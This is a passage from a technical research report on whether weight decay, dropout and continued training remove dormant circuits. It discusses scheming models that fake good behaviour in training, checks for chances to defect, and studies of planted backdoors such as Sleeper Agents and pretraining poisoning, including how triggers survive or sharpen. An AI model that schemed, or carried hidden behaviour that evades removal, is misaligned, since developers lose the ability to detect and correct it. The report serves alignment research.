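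It is also unclear how to apply the law to mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. The law gives a best timescale of 1.7% of the run if we count only the parameters in use (about 2,500 tokens per parameter), and 8.6% if we count all of them (about 113 tokens per parameter). The model's actual timescale was at most 8.7%, which is close to the second figure. This may be a coincidence, because Bergsma and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with AdamW that use all their parameters for every token.

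Developers may have little reason to follow the law precisely. For a 111-million-parameter model with 200 tokens per parameter, tuning the decay coefficient lowered the loss only from 2.810 to 2.805. A laboratory could choose a coefficient several times higher or lower than the best one with little effect on the loss, but the surviving fraction of an idle weight would change by orders of magnitude. Developers who wanted to use decay against idle circuits would therefore have some room to do so.

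### Post-training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason and behave safely, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The learning rates in this stage can be hundreds of times lower. Suppose a reinforcement-learning stage uses a rate of 0.000001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 for 5,000 steps. These are illustrative values, not a particular laboratory's recipe. Cumulative decay is

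0.000001 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 0.0005

Over 5,000 steps, an unused weight loses 0.05% of its size, and a signal that passes through three such weights loses 0.15%. At this rate, a weight would take about 7 million steps to lose half its size. Raising the weight decay coefficient from the usual 0.1 to 10 would still remove only about 5% in 5,000 steps.

Limited numerical precision could reduce the shrinkage further. Each step would shrink a weight by one part in 10 million, but the bfloat16 number format stores fewer than three significant digits. If the training software stores the weights only in that format, without a more precise copy, ordinary rounding cancels the shrinkage at every step.

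During reinforcement learning at these settings, the gradient can change a weight far more than decay does. If the gradient pushed a weight of 0.02 in the same direction at every step, it could change the weight by about 0.005, a quarter of its size, while decay changes it by 0.00001. If a hidden behaviour disappears during this stage, the gradient is almost certainly the cause.

The next table compares the cumulative decay at each stage with that in the cleanup phase of Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network. The DeepSeek figures are still based on the assumption that the learning rate fell over the last fifth of training.

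| Training | Steps | Cumulative decay | Left of a weight with no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup phase, modular addition | 4,600 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Illustrative pretraining run | 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro pretraining | about 350,000 | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash pretraining | about 424,000 | 10.4 | 0.003% |
| Illustrative reinforcement learning | 5,000 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

The cleanup phase alone lasted three times as many decay timescales as the whole illustrative run, but long modern runs last even more timescales than the cleanup phase. In this respect, grokking experiments do not exaggerate what weight decay could do over a full pretraining run.

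Small-network experiments do exaggerate the pressure from weight decay in another way. At the modular-addition network's decay coefficient of 1, a weight of 0.02 needs an average push of about 2% of the gradient's typical size to keep from shrinking, ten times what it needs at the usual coefficient of 0.1. More training steps can't make up for this difference, so a circuit with slight but steady support from the gradient could disappear from the small network but survive indefinitely in the language model.

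How much weight decay shrinks a scheming circuit therefore depends on when the circuit forms. To scheme, a model has to understand that it is in training and have goals that extend beyond training. If these develop only late in pretraining or during reinforcement learning, weight decay has very little time to act on any dormant branch that comes with them. It would shrink a branch much more if the branch formed early and stayed idle for most of a long pretraining run, but a model that early in training may not be capable of scheming.

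### Muon and other newer optimizers

Muon changes how the gradient supports a weight, but its decay step still multiplies every weight by (1 − η·λ), so the basic calculation of shrinkage is the same. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes the common practice of rescaling Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's, so that developers can use the same learning rate and decay coefficient for both. DeepSeek also does this, so the estimates for its models use the ordinary formula.

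Muon's updates differ from AdamW's because Muon combines recent gradients for a whole weight matrix and then gives every direction in the result roughly equal strength. If a neuron's incoming weights all have zero gradient, they still get no update and decay as they would under AdamW. But a single idle weight can get an update even though its own gradient is zero, if other weights in the matrix are active.

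Muon also amplifies weak directions in the update. DeepSeek-V4's version repeats a simple calculation ten times to make the directions about equally strong, and its published constants imply that a very weak direction can be amplified up to about 80,000 times. A rarely used circuit with its own direction could therefore get almost as large an update as a circuit in constant use. In a weight matrix whose longer side is 4,096, a direction of strength 1 needs an average update of just under 1% of the maximum to offset decay. Muon amplifies noise too, so a weak signal still has to be consistent.

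The noise floor seems broadly similar under Muon, at least when developers rescale its updates. In the largest run in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, the formula for AdamW was only roughly right under ordinary decay, predicting a typical weight of 0.049 at the final learning rate when the measured size was about 0.029. It happened to be much closer when decay fell with the square of the learning rate, predicting 0.155 when the measured size was about 0.16.

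The squared rule appeals to developers because it speeds up training. In that largest run, it reached the same loss as ordinary decay in about 30% fewer steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* reports that Thinking Machines Lab used a rule of this form for its large model Inkling. In the illustrative pretraining run, the squared rule would lower cumulative decay from 1.5 to 1.0, so a weight idle from the start would keep 37% of its size instead of 22%. A weight idle for only the last fifth of the run would keep more than 99%.

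Some newer optimizers may not need weight decay. *Muown* (2026) describes a version of Muon that controls the size of each row of a weight matrix directly. In one comparison with 500-million-parameter models, its best run used no decay. Without decay, idle weights could still lose influence if the optimizer rescaled them along with active ones, as Hyperball does, but the decay formula would no longer describe how fast.

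Real weights can shrink much less than that formula predicts. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 28,000 steps with a decay coefficient of 0.15 for the first 44% of the run and none afterwards. The learning rate was 0.01, so cumulative decay reached about 18.5, enough to shrink a weight with no updates to about a hundred-millionth of its original size. But when decay ended, the norms of the weight matrices were still 12–16% of those in a run without decay. New updates had evidently replaced almost everything that decay removed. We can't tell from the norms whether those updates were useful or mostly noise.

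By the end of training, the norms had recovered to 60–66% of those in the run without decay. The model's loss was 0.26 higher than that run's when decay ended, fell below it after 73% of training, and finished 0.028 lower. Arefin and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to smaller weights, which make each later update proportionally larger. They got a similar gain in a smaller model by fixing the norms and copying only the relative step sizes. This agrees with the earlier evidence that decay improves loss mainly by controlling step size.

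The same experiments show that cumulative decay doesn't fully determine the outcome of training. Arefin and colleagues compared three schedules, each with a cumulative decay of about 2.1, on a 162-million-parameter model. The improvement in loss more than doubled when they spread the decay over 3,564 steps instead of 700. A weight with no updates would shrink by the same amount under all three schedules, but the schedules differ in how they affect updates made during the decay period.

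At three model sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, weight decay during the first 10% of training lowered the final loss, while the same amount starting 60% of the way through raised it. If developers therefore used decay only in this early period, they would put strong pressure on circuits that were idle at the start of training and none on those that formed later.

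## Why dropout and other noise favour duplicated computation

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network has to learn to do its task with whatever remains. This favours spare copies of useful computation. Dropout puts almost no pressure on computation that training never uses, whereas weight decay shrinks a dormant branch, even if slowly.

### Dropout, skipped layers and added noise

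In ordinary dropout, each neuron has a fixed chance, called the dropout rate, of outputting zero on any given training example. The training software scales up the other neurons' outputs so that the average signal stays the same. At a rate of 10%, it multiplies them by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends.

Stochastic depth, or layer dropout, skips whole layers at random. A transformer can still work when this happens because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a skipped layer adds nothing. Developers can also add random numbers to the weights or activations.

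Dropout and other noise make a network's output vary even when the input stays the same. With a squared-error loss, the average loss is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output, so training with noise penalizes that variance.

### The penalty in a linear model

Suppose a model's output is a sum of contributions *c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, each a weight times an input. With a dropout rate of *p*, each contribution is *c*ᵢ/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*, and zero otherwise. Its average is still *c*ᵢ, and its variance is *c*ᵢ²·*p*/(1 − *p*). Since each input drops out independently, the variances add:

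average loss = (target − sum of *c*ᵢ)² + *p*/(1 − *p*) · (sum of *c*ᵢ²)

At a dropout rate of 10%, the coefficient *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.111. Suppose that two inputs are identical and always equal to 1, and that their weights must sum to 1 to give the right answer. If one weight is 1 and the other 0, the penalty is 0.111. If both are 0.5, it falls to 0.111 × (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.056, because dropout rarely removes both inputs at once. With ten identical inputs, an even split would lower it to 0.011.

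As shown earlier, an L2 penalty also favours an even split where weights add, as they do here, but not where they multiply. Dropout on the neurons between multiplied weights still favours two paths over one, because the split still halves the penalty. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves that when a linear network with one hidden layer is trained with dropout, every hidden neuron in the best solution has equal influence, measured by the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deeper linear networks, where the penalty includes the squared strengths of the paths through the network.

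Dropout can also eliminate weak computation. Mianjy and colleagues showed that, when a network's two layers share their weights, the best solution subtracts the same amount from the strength of every direction and eliminates any direction no stronger than that amount. In the earlier example, the task has directions of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With ten hidden neurons and a dropout rate of 50%, their formula subtracts 0.2, which eliminates the weakest direction. With 100 neurons, it subtracts only 0.03 and all five directions remain, because a wider network has more room for copies.

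### Silent branches and cancelling ones

A dormant branch contributes nothing on any training example, so it adds nothing to the variance. Switching off a neuron that already outputs zero has no effect, so dropout neither directly removes a dormant branch nor favours copying it. Weight decay and random drift, if present in training, still affect the branch's weights.

Dropout also penalizes rarely used computation only lightly. Its penalty depends on a feature's average squared contribution, so a feature that appears in one example out of 1,000 incurs a thousandth of the penalty of an equally strong feature that is always present. A norm penalty on the feature's weights would be the same in both cases. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) finds that, in logistic regression, dropout favours rare but useful features. Dropout is therefore poorly suited to eroding rarely used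 behaviour.

Dropout multiplies activations, so it has no effect on a silent neuron, whose activation is zero. Adding noise of a fixed size to that activation does disturb the output through the neuron's outgoing weights, so the gradient shrinks those weights. A branch could escape this pressure if a later gate stayed shut despite the noise.

Dropout does act on computation that is active but cancels out. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Without noise, the pair has no effect on the loss. With 10% dropout, the pair adds a variance of 0.222 to the output, and the gradient shrinks both contributions. This may be related to a result in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022). In small networks trained to copy an input, more dropout led to less irrelevant information from the inputs and more redundancy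 in the hidden layers.

Large language models seem to contain a lot of partial cancellation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suggest that the dropout in their designs may be the reason. This is weak evidence, because these two families differ from the others in many ways. In the OLMo 7B model, the reversals were absent after 5% of training, appeared by 21%, and then strengthened despite weight decay, so weight decay evidently doesn't remove a computation just because it looks wasteful. The reversals may be useful, for example if one layer proposes several interpretations of a word and the next removes the wrong ones.

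A schemer may also check for a chance to defect during training, even if it never finds one. If switching off a few neurons sometimes made this check come out positive by mistake, the model would misbehave and the loss would rise. The gradient could then weaken the defecting behaviour or make the check more reliable. It is unclear which would happen, but a more reliable check would make the schemer less likely to reveal itself by accident.

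### Copies that compete for space

Dropout could still affect surplus computation indirectly, because copies of useful computation take up neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks that learned three simple logic tasks at dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Dropout reduced the estimated number of distinct features by up to half. The paper attributes this to redundant copies, which use up capacity and crowd out less essential features. The reduction was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones, which supports this explanation and agrees with the calculation for linear networks. But the features crowded out in these networks were active in training. A dormant branch would be crowded out only if useful circuits overwrote its weights, and a large model has more room for both.

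Other comparisons also find more redundancy in networks trained with dropout, though they measure it in different ways. *RED* (2021) presents a method that compresses image networks by merging redundant neurons. Dropout considerably increased the share of parameters that merging removed, with large differences between runs. The method's creators had expected a decrease. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), 50% dropout in one layer of an image network greatly reduced the number of neurons that each responded to a single recognizable concept, which could make a network harder to inspect.

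The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tried to change individual facts in BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. A gradient-based editing method succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout, but a method that edits activations showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some, but they did not locate such copies.

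If this is right, regularization is less likely to work against scheming. A schemer's inference that it should behave well in training produces the outputs that training rewards. Dropout would therefore favour backup copies of that inference, just as it favours backup copies of facts, and developers who later tried to remove the inference would have to find every copy.

### Networks that tolerate missing parts

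Networks trained with dropout can still work after many of their neurons are removed. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits at various dropout rates, then switched off random neurons during testing. Networks trained at 10% dropout still worked with up to about 60% of their neurons switched off. With 70% switched off, networks trained at dropout rates below about 25% failed, and more training data increased their loss. For networks trained at rates between about 25% and 70%, more data still reduced the loss. Networks trained at higher rates could not learn properly.

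The same approach works for whole layers of a language model. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, trained a 16-layer model while skipping each layer 20% of the time, a method they call LayerDrop. After they deleted every other layer, the remaining eight reached a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text without further training, and fine-tuning improved this only to 20.56. The full model scored 18.3, but on separate test text. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same deletion. Deleting the first or last half of the model did much more damage than deleting alternate layers, so the layers were not interchangeable.

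*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to a larger model, Llama 2 7B. The model was trained on a further 52 billion tokens, with a dropout rate that rose from zero in the first layer to 10% in the last. An added loss also trained it to predict the next word from its intermediate layers. For predictions read out after layer 16 of 32, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.12, compared with 1,900 in the original model. Perplexity at the final layer hardly changed. The added loss may account for much of the improvement at layer 16, because the original model had never been trained to predict from intermediate layers. LayerDrop is therefore better evidence for the effect of skipping layers alone.

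### Noise and long chains of reasoning

A more hopeful argument is that noise should penalize long chains of reasoning more than short ones, because a computation with many steps can fail at any of them. Noise might therefore add to the speed disadvantage of scheming and favour honest models.

The linear model supports the first part of this argument. Suppose a signal of strength 1 passes through *k* steps, and at each step *n* neurons do the same job and pass on their average. With 10% dropout, the variance of the final output is

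(1 + 0.111/*n*)^*k* − 1

| Neurons per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.694 | 1.868 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.310 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.117 |

A ten-step chain with one neuron per step has about 17 times the variance of a single one-neuron step. Duplicating each step across ten neurons reduces the chain's variance to about that of the single step, so a network with enough neurons can keep a long computation despite the noise.

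*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) makes the same point about information. If a network stores information without redundancy, each dropout layer erases a fraction of what is left. At 10% dropout, about 0.5% of the original capacity would survive 50 layers. With an error-correcting code, the network loses about 10% of its capacity once and can then carry the rest through every layer. Marshall and Kirchner trained a network to reproduce its input under dropout and confirmed that it did not lose information exponentially with depth. Higher dropout rates also made its internal code more redundant.

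Some results from Elhoushi and colleagues fit the hopeful argument better. When they applied their method to Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on school mathematics problems but only from 60.0% to 59.2% on a test of everyday common sense, so multi-step reasoning may have suffered most. However, accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions also fell, from 66.5% to 60.5%, and the drop in mathematics was much smaller in Llama 2 13B, from 29.3% to 27.4%. The training loss on intermediate layers also pushes a model to reach its answer early, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from skipped layers.

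Even if noise hinders long computations, it hinders honest planning as much as scheming. It puts a schemer at a disadvantage only on steps that an honest model would not need, and only if those steps do not use circuits that the model already protects from noise for other work. Carlsmith's ten-step decision to play along may need few extra copies if it uses the model's general planning circuits. Reasoning that a model writes out is also less exposed to noise, because a small disturbance inside the network often leaves the next word unchanged. Noise would put the most pressure on small models with little spare capacity, which are also the least likely to scheme.

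### Backup behaviour without dropout

Developers can't avoid redundancy just by leaving out dropout. Researchers studying GPT-2 had found attention heads that took over when others failed, and suspected dropout was the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout or skipped layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt.

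Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer. Dropout is therefore not necessary for backup behaviour, although it may still increase it.

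This ability is puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the backup looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would act as a kind of natural dropout, but they did not test this.

Some of what looks like backup may not come from spare copies. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in several model families and found that the rest of the model often compensated, though incompletely and by amounts that varied greatly from one word to the next. They attribute perhaps 30% of this compensation to the final normalization layer. Removing a head usually makes the total signal smaller, so normalization scales up everything that remains. They also suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with later ones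 acting only if earlier ones haven't done it. In that case the later heads would be useful on other inputs, so weight decay would not tend to remove them.

Image models show a similar pattern. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) concludes that redundancy spread across many neurons is probably a natural property of what neural networks learn. The amount of redundancy depends heavily on the model's training data.

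### Dropout in current language models

Dropout was once standard in language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, released between 2018 and 2020, all used a rate of 10%. It then largely disappeared from large-scale pretraining. As Elhoushi and colleagues note, the papers on GPT-3 and the first Llama models don't mention it, and Google's PaLM used none in pretraining but 10% when fine-tuning on small datasets. Labs that don't publish their training methods may still use it.

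The main reason is that models overfit little when they train for a single pass through the data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed a dropout rate of zero for the first pass and higher rates for later passes. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found that skipping layers prevented overfitting over multiple passes, but noted that the most expensive models train for only one.

Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT models and two Pythia language models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with and without dropout. The models without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

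Dropout could return to pretraining if a shortage of new text leads developers to repeat their data more often. For now, it is more likely to appear in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and models train on them several times. A model already has most of its circuits by then, so dropout would favour copies of whichever ones produce good behaviour in fine-tuning. In a scheming model, these would include the reasoning behind its pretence.

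## Whether planted hidden behaviours fade with further training

Researchers can plant a dormant branch in a model and test whether it fades. They train the model to do something unusual whenever a certain trigger appears in its input, continue training without the trigger, and then measure how often the trigger still works. Security researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor. A schemer's defecting behaviour would be dormant in much the same way.

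A planted behaviour can fade in three ways. Weight decay may shrink the weights behind it because nothing in the new data supports them. Gradient updates that improve other computations on the new data may overwrite weights the behaviour shares with them. Developers may also train against the behaviour directly by showing the model the trigger followed by an ordinary response. Only the first is the passive effect that "use it or lose it" relies on. The other two act through the gradient and would occur without any regularizer.

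Researchers could measure passive decay by training copies of a model on the same trigger-free data with different decay coefficients. This comparison is imperfect because stronger decay also raises the effective learning rate, which speeds up overwriting. They could measure the effect of directed training by comparing runs with and without examples of the trigger. Most studies of planted behaviours make neither comparison.

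### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), started much of this work. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to write insecure code or repeat a hostile phrase. The planted behaviours could survive further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to bring out its bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

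The behaviours lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write hidden reasoning about deceiving their training process. They still lasted well in models trained on the answers alone, without the reasoning that had led to them.

This is only a weak test of weight decay. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes and kinds of reasoning, not decay coefficients, and safety training is usually too short and gentle for decay to have much effect. In the earlier example of a reinforcement-learning stage, an unused weight lost only 0.05% of its size. Reinforcement learning often also adds a KL penalty for departing from the model's earlier outputs, which may help preserve existing behaviour.

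The effect of model size is also evidence against passive decay, which shrinks an unsupported weight by the same fraction in small and large models. Overwriting could depend on size, because a larger model may have more room to learn something new without disturbing the weights behind an old behaviour. The effect of reasoning is harder to explain. Perhaps a behaviour that a model reaches by reasoning relies more on the model's general skills, which safety training keeps in use.

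### Behaviours planted during pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their behaviours after pretraining, with a large amount of fine-tuning data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four behaviours during pretraining, in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of them, producing gibberish, repeating the prompt and complying with harmful requests, depended on a trigger. The fourth was a bias toward certain products or false facts, which needed no trigger and so was not dormant. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

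After this training, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. The prompt-repeating behaviour and the bias also persisted. Compliance with harmful requests did not measurably persist. With the trigger present, the models gave unsafe answers about as often as models in which the behaviour had never been planted.

Directed training may not explain this exception, because the gibberish survived similar training. The fine-tuning data showed ordinary requests followed by coherent answers, just as the safety data showed harmful requests followed by safe ones. The models may instead have learned the gibberish better. Zhang and colleagues point out that they trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of text, so their models may not have been capable enough to give coherent answers to harmful requests. Even here, the trigger still had some effect, because it often made the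 answers incoherent.

The pretraining followed the published recipe for OLMo, an open language model, but with a shorter learning-rate schedule, and the researchers did not vary weight decay. The planted documents were spread throughout the data, so they reinforced the behaviours until pretraining ended. The results show what survives fine-tuning, but not what would survive long pretraining without those documents.

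In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted behaviour fades with further training. They took a version of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that was halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training it on ordinary text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly declined.

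In another run, they planted the behaviour 1,000 steps before the end of Pythia's 143,000-step schedule, then trained on ordinary text for the remaining steps at the schedule's lowest learning rate. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last.

Weight decay probably explains little of either decline. Souly and colleagues kept Pythia's own optimizer settings and did not vary the decay coefficient. But even with a coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, which is higher than Pythia's, a weight that no gradient maintains would lose only about 9% of its size in 3,000 steps, and far less in the run at the end of the schedule. Gradients from the new text must have caused most of both declines.

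Training on ordinary text also made the trigger more exact. Soon after planting, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch to German. These false alarms quickly became rare, while the response to the real trigger weakened only slowly. This is probably because a loose trigger sometimes goes off on ordinary text and raises the loss, so training corrects it, while an exact trigger never goes off on ordinary text. Training could also make a schemer's check for a chance to defect more exact in the same way.

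Souly and colleagues found some evidence for slow fading when they trained models from scratch with the planted documents scattered through the data. The behaviour took hold after about the same number of planted documents in every run, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. If ordinary text erased the behaviour quickly, longer runs should have needed more planted documents. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some fading, but the number needed also stayed about the same when they halved or doubled the ordinary text for models of a fixed size.

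The behaviours they planted in pretraining did not survive fine-tuning, unlike the behaviours in *Sleeper Agents*. They note that their models were smaller and had no hidden reasoning, and that they used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Any of these could explain the difference.

### Benchmark questions that models forget

The experiments on triggered behaviours do not vary weight decay, but one on memorized text does. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven standard tests into pretraining data, repeating some of them 144 times. They measured how much a model remembered by how much more accurate it was on these questions than on similar ones it had never seen. Once the insertions stop, the memory is close to dormant, because it rarely helps the model predict later text.

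The main model had 124 million parameters and trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The inserted questions appeared only between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. At 60, the model still did better on every group of repeated questions. By 140, the extra accuracy had disappeared, even for the questions that had appeared 144 times.

Bordt and colleagues then resumed training from the point where the insertions ended, using four different decay coefficients and keeping everything else the same. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. They followed the forgetting over 62,500 steps at the usual coefficient of 0.1, but needed only about 120 steps at the strongest setting. All the copies started with the same memory, so decay must have sped up forgetting and not merely kept the memory from forming. Han and colleagues could not separate these two effects. The strongest setting probably also damaged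 much else in the model, as very strong decay did in Doshi and colleagues' small networks.

Weight decay was not necessary for forgetting, however. A model trained without it still forgot much of what it had memorized, only somewhat more slowly. The difference was clearest for the questions repeated 144 times. At 140 tokens per parameter, the run with decay showed no extra accuracy on these questions, while the run without decay still showed a statistically significant amount. So overwriting caused most of the forgetting, and decay helped to complete it, possibly in part by speeding up the overwriting.

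When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the insertions, instead of on new text, forgetting levelled off and some memory remained. Weight decay acts in both cases, so the difference must come from the gradients. Once a model has fitted a small dataset, further passes over the data may change it little. If planted behaviours fade in the same way, fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset would overwrite less of them than the same number of steps on new text.

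### How well cumulative decay predicts forgetting

Bordt and colleagues also used weight decay to estimate forgetting in models too large for such experiments. They calculated the fraction of an old gradient update that remains after later decay, which is the same e^(−*S*) as in the earlier calculations. (They call this fraction the cumulative weight decay, but elsewhere this report uses that name for the sum *S*.) In all four runs with different coefficients, the memory faded faster than this fraction fell, so they hypothesize that models forget at least as fast as this fraction falls.

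On this basis, they conclude that the finished OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the text from the first 40% of its training. For Llama 3 405B, the same is true of the first 10%, assuming a decay coefficient of 0.1.

The estimate is loose. In addition to their experiment on the 124-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, then continued with ordinary data. The insertions raised accuracy by 15 percentage points in OLMo-1B and 17 in OLMo-7B. The table compares how much of that gain remained with how much of an unsupported weight would remain.

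| Model | Steps after the questions | Left of an unsupported weight | Left of the extra accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | about 24,000 | about 33% | none measurable |
| OLMo-1B | about 3,500 | at least 87% | 4% |
| OLMo-7B | 25,000 | at least 47% | 13% |

The weight figures are estimates from published training recipes, all with a decay coefficient of 0.1. For the smallest model, the assumed learning rate peaks at 0.0006, the value GPT-3's developers used at this size, and follows a cosine decline. For the OLMo models, the estimates use the peak rates of 0.0004 and 0.0003 throughout. The OLMo models' actual rates were lower by the time the questions appeared, so more of an unsupported weight would have remained than these estimates show.

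Part of the gap could arise because reductions in successive weights multiply. If three weights in a row each keep 33% of their size, the signal through them falls to about 4%. That might explain the smallest model's result, but not OLMo-1B's. Six weights in a row that each keep 87% would still pass on about 43% of the signal, but OLMo-1B kept only 4% of the extra accuracy. The estimate also fails to explain the run without decay, for which it predicts no forgetting.

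Forgetting also depended on model size in a way that passive decay does not predict. OLMo-7B has about 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share of its gain. This would make sense if each new text overwrites a smaller part of a larger model. It also fits the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that planted behaviours last longer in larger models. But Bordt and colleagues measured this ratio with only two models and caution that random strings and other unique information might fade at a different rate from test questions.

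The estimate can also overstate forgetting. It counts an old update as gone once decay has shrunk it, but later updates may have maintained what the model learned from it. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that early data continue to affect the path of training. A schemer's inference that it should behave well in training could persist this way. The estimate is useful only for information that later training does not maintain.

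### Planting a second behaviour

Developers who suspect that a model has a hidden behaviour usually don't know its trigger, so they can't train against it directly. One proposal is to plant a second behaviour with a known trigger, in the hope that this displaces the first, and then remove the second.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model that they trained to work as an agent with access to tools such as email and file storage. Each experiment began with a model that already had one planted behaviour. The second one failed to take hold in 15 cases. In the other 100, the original behaviour ended up as follows:

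| Outcome for the original behaviour | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognized the old trigger but no longer took the old action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

The further training used a learning rate of 0.00003, falling along a cosine curve, and two passes over a dataset, which would take roughly 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues do not list a weight decay coefficient and did not vary it. Even a coefficient of 0.1 would have shrunk an unsupported weight by less than 1%, so the erased behaviours did not disappear through passive decay.

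It is less clear what kind of overwriting erased the planted behaviours. The experiments had no comparison run in which a model with a planted behaviour trained for equally long on ordinary data alone. The second behaviour taught the model to look for one kind of trigger and respond in a new way, which is much closer to the original behaviour than ordinary text is. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations, the original was always either erased or rerouted. In 6 of the 10 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time. This suggests that the second behaviour often took over computation the first had used. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often unrelated fine-tuning would erase a hidden behaviour.

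How reliably a behaviour appears at first is a poor predictor of how long it will last. Huang and colleagues took five of the most durable behaviours and taught them again using demonstrations from a different AI model. Like the originals, the new versions worked every time before further training, but further training erased four of the five. In Pythia, Souly and colleagues tested three ways of mixing the planted examples into the data. All three gave near-perfect success at first, but the behaviour then faded at different rates, and a version that declined faster early on was ahead after 3,000 steps.

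Planted behaviours also lasted longer when a model had several of them than when it had one. In models with two to four, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 existing behaviours, or about 36%.

After planting the second behaviour, Huang and colleagues trained the model to act normally when the second trigger appeared. The original behaviour was then nearly absent in 35 of 40 runs, although many of those runs had already lost it at the previous stage. In one version of this training, the model learned to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action, and it continued to recognize that trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had returned to normal behaviour. As in the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, part of a circuit can remain after the behaviour it produced has disappeared.

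### Training directed at one behaviour

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of training aimed at removing a planted behaviour from ordinary forgetting more clearly than any other study. It covers six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of which had eight planted behaviours. These included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and repeating a fixed sentence. To remove one behaviour, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the passages contained that behaviour's trigger followed by a normal continuation. They trained a control model for 20 steps on ordinary text with no triggers.

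In the control model, the planted behaviours worked as well as before. In the other models, the targeted behaviour almost always disappeared. Training ran for 20 steps of 1,024 passages each, so the whole difference came from about 200 of the 20,480 passages. The learning rate was 0.00003, and the published settings list the Adam optimizer without a decay coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, decay would have shrunk a weight by less than 0.01% over the 20 steps.

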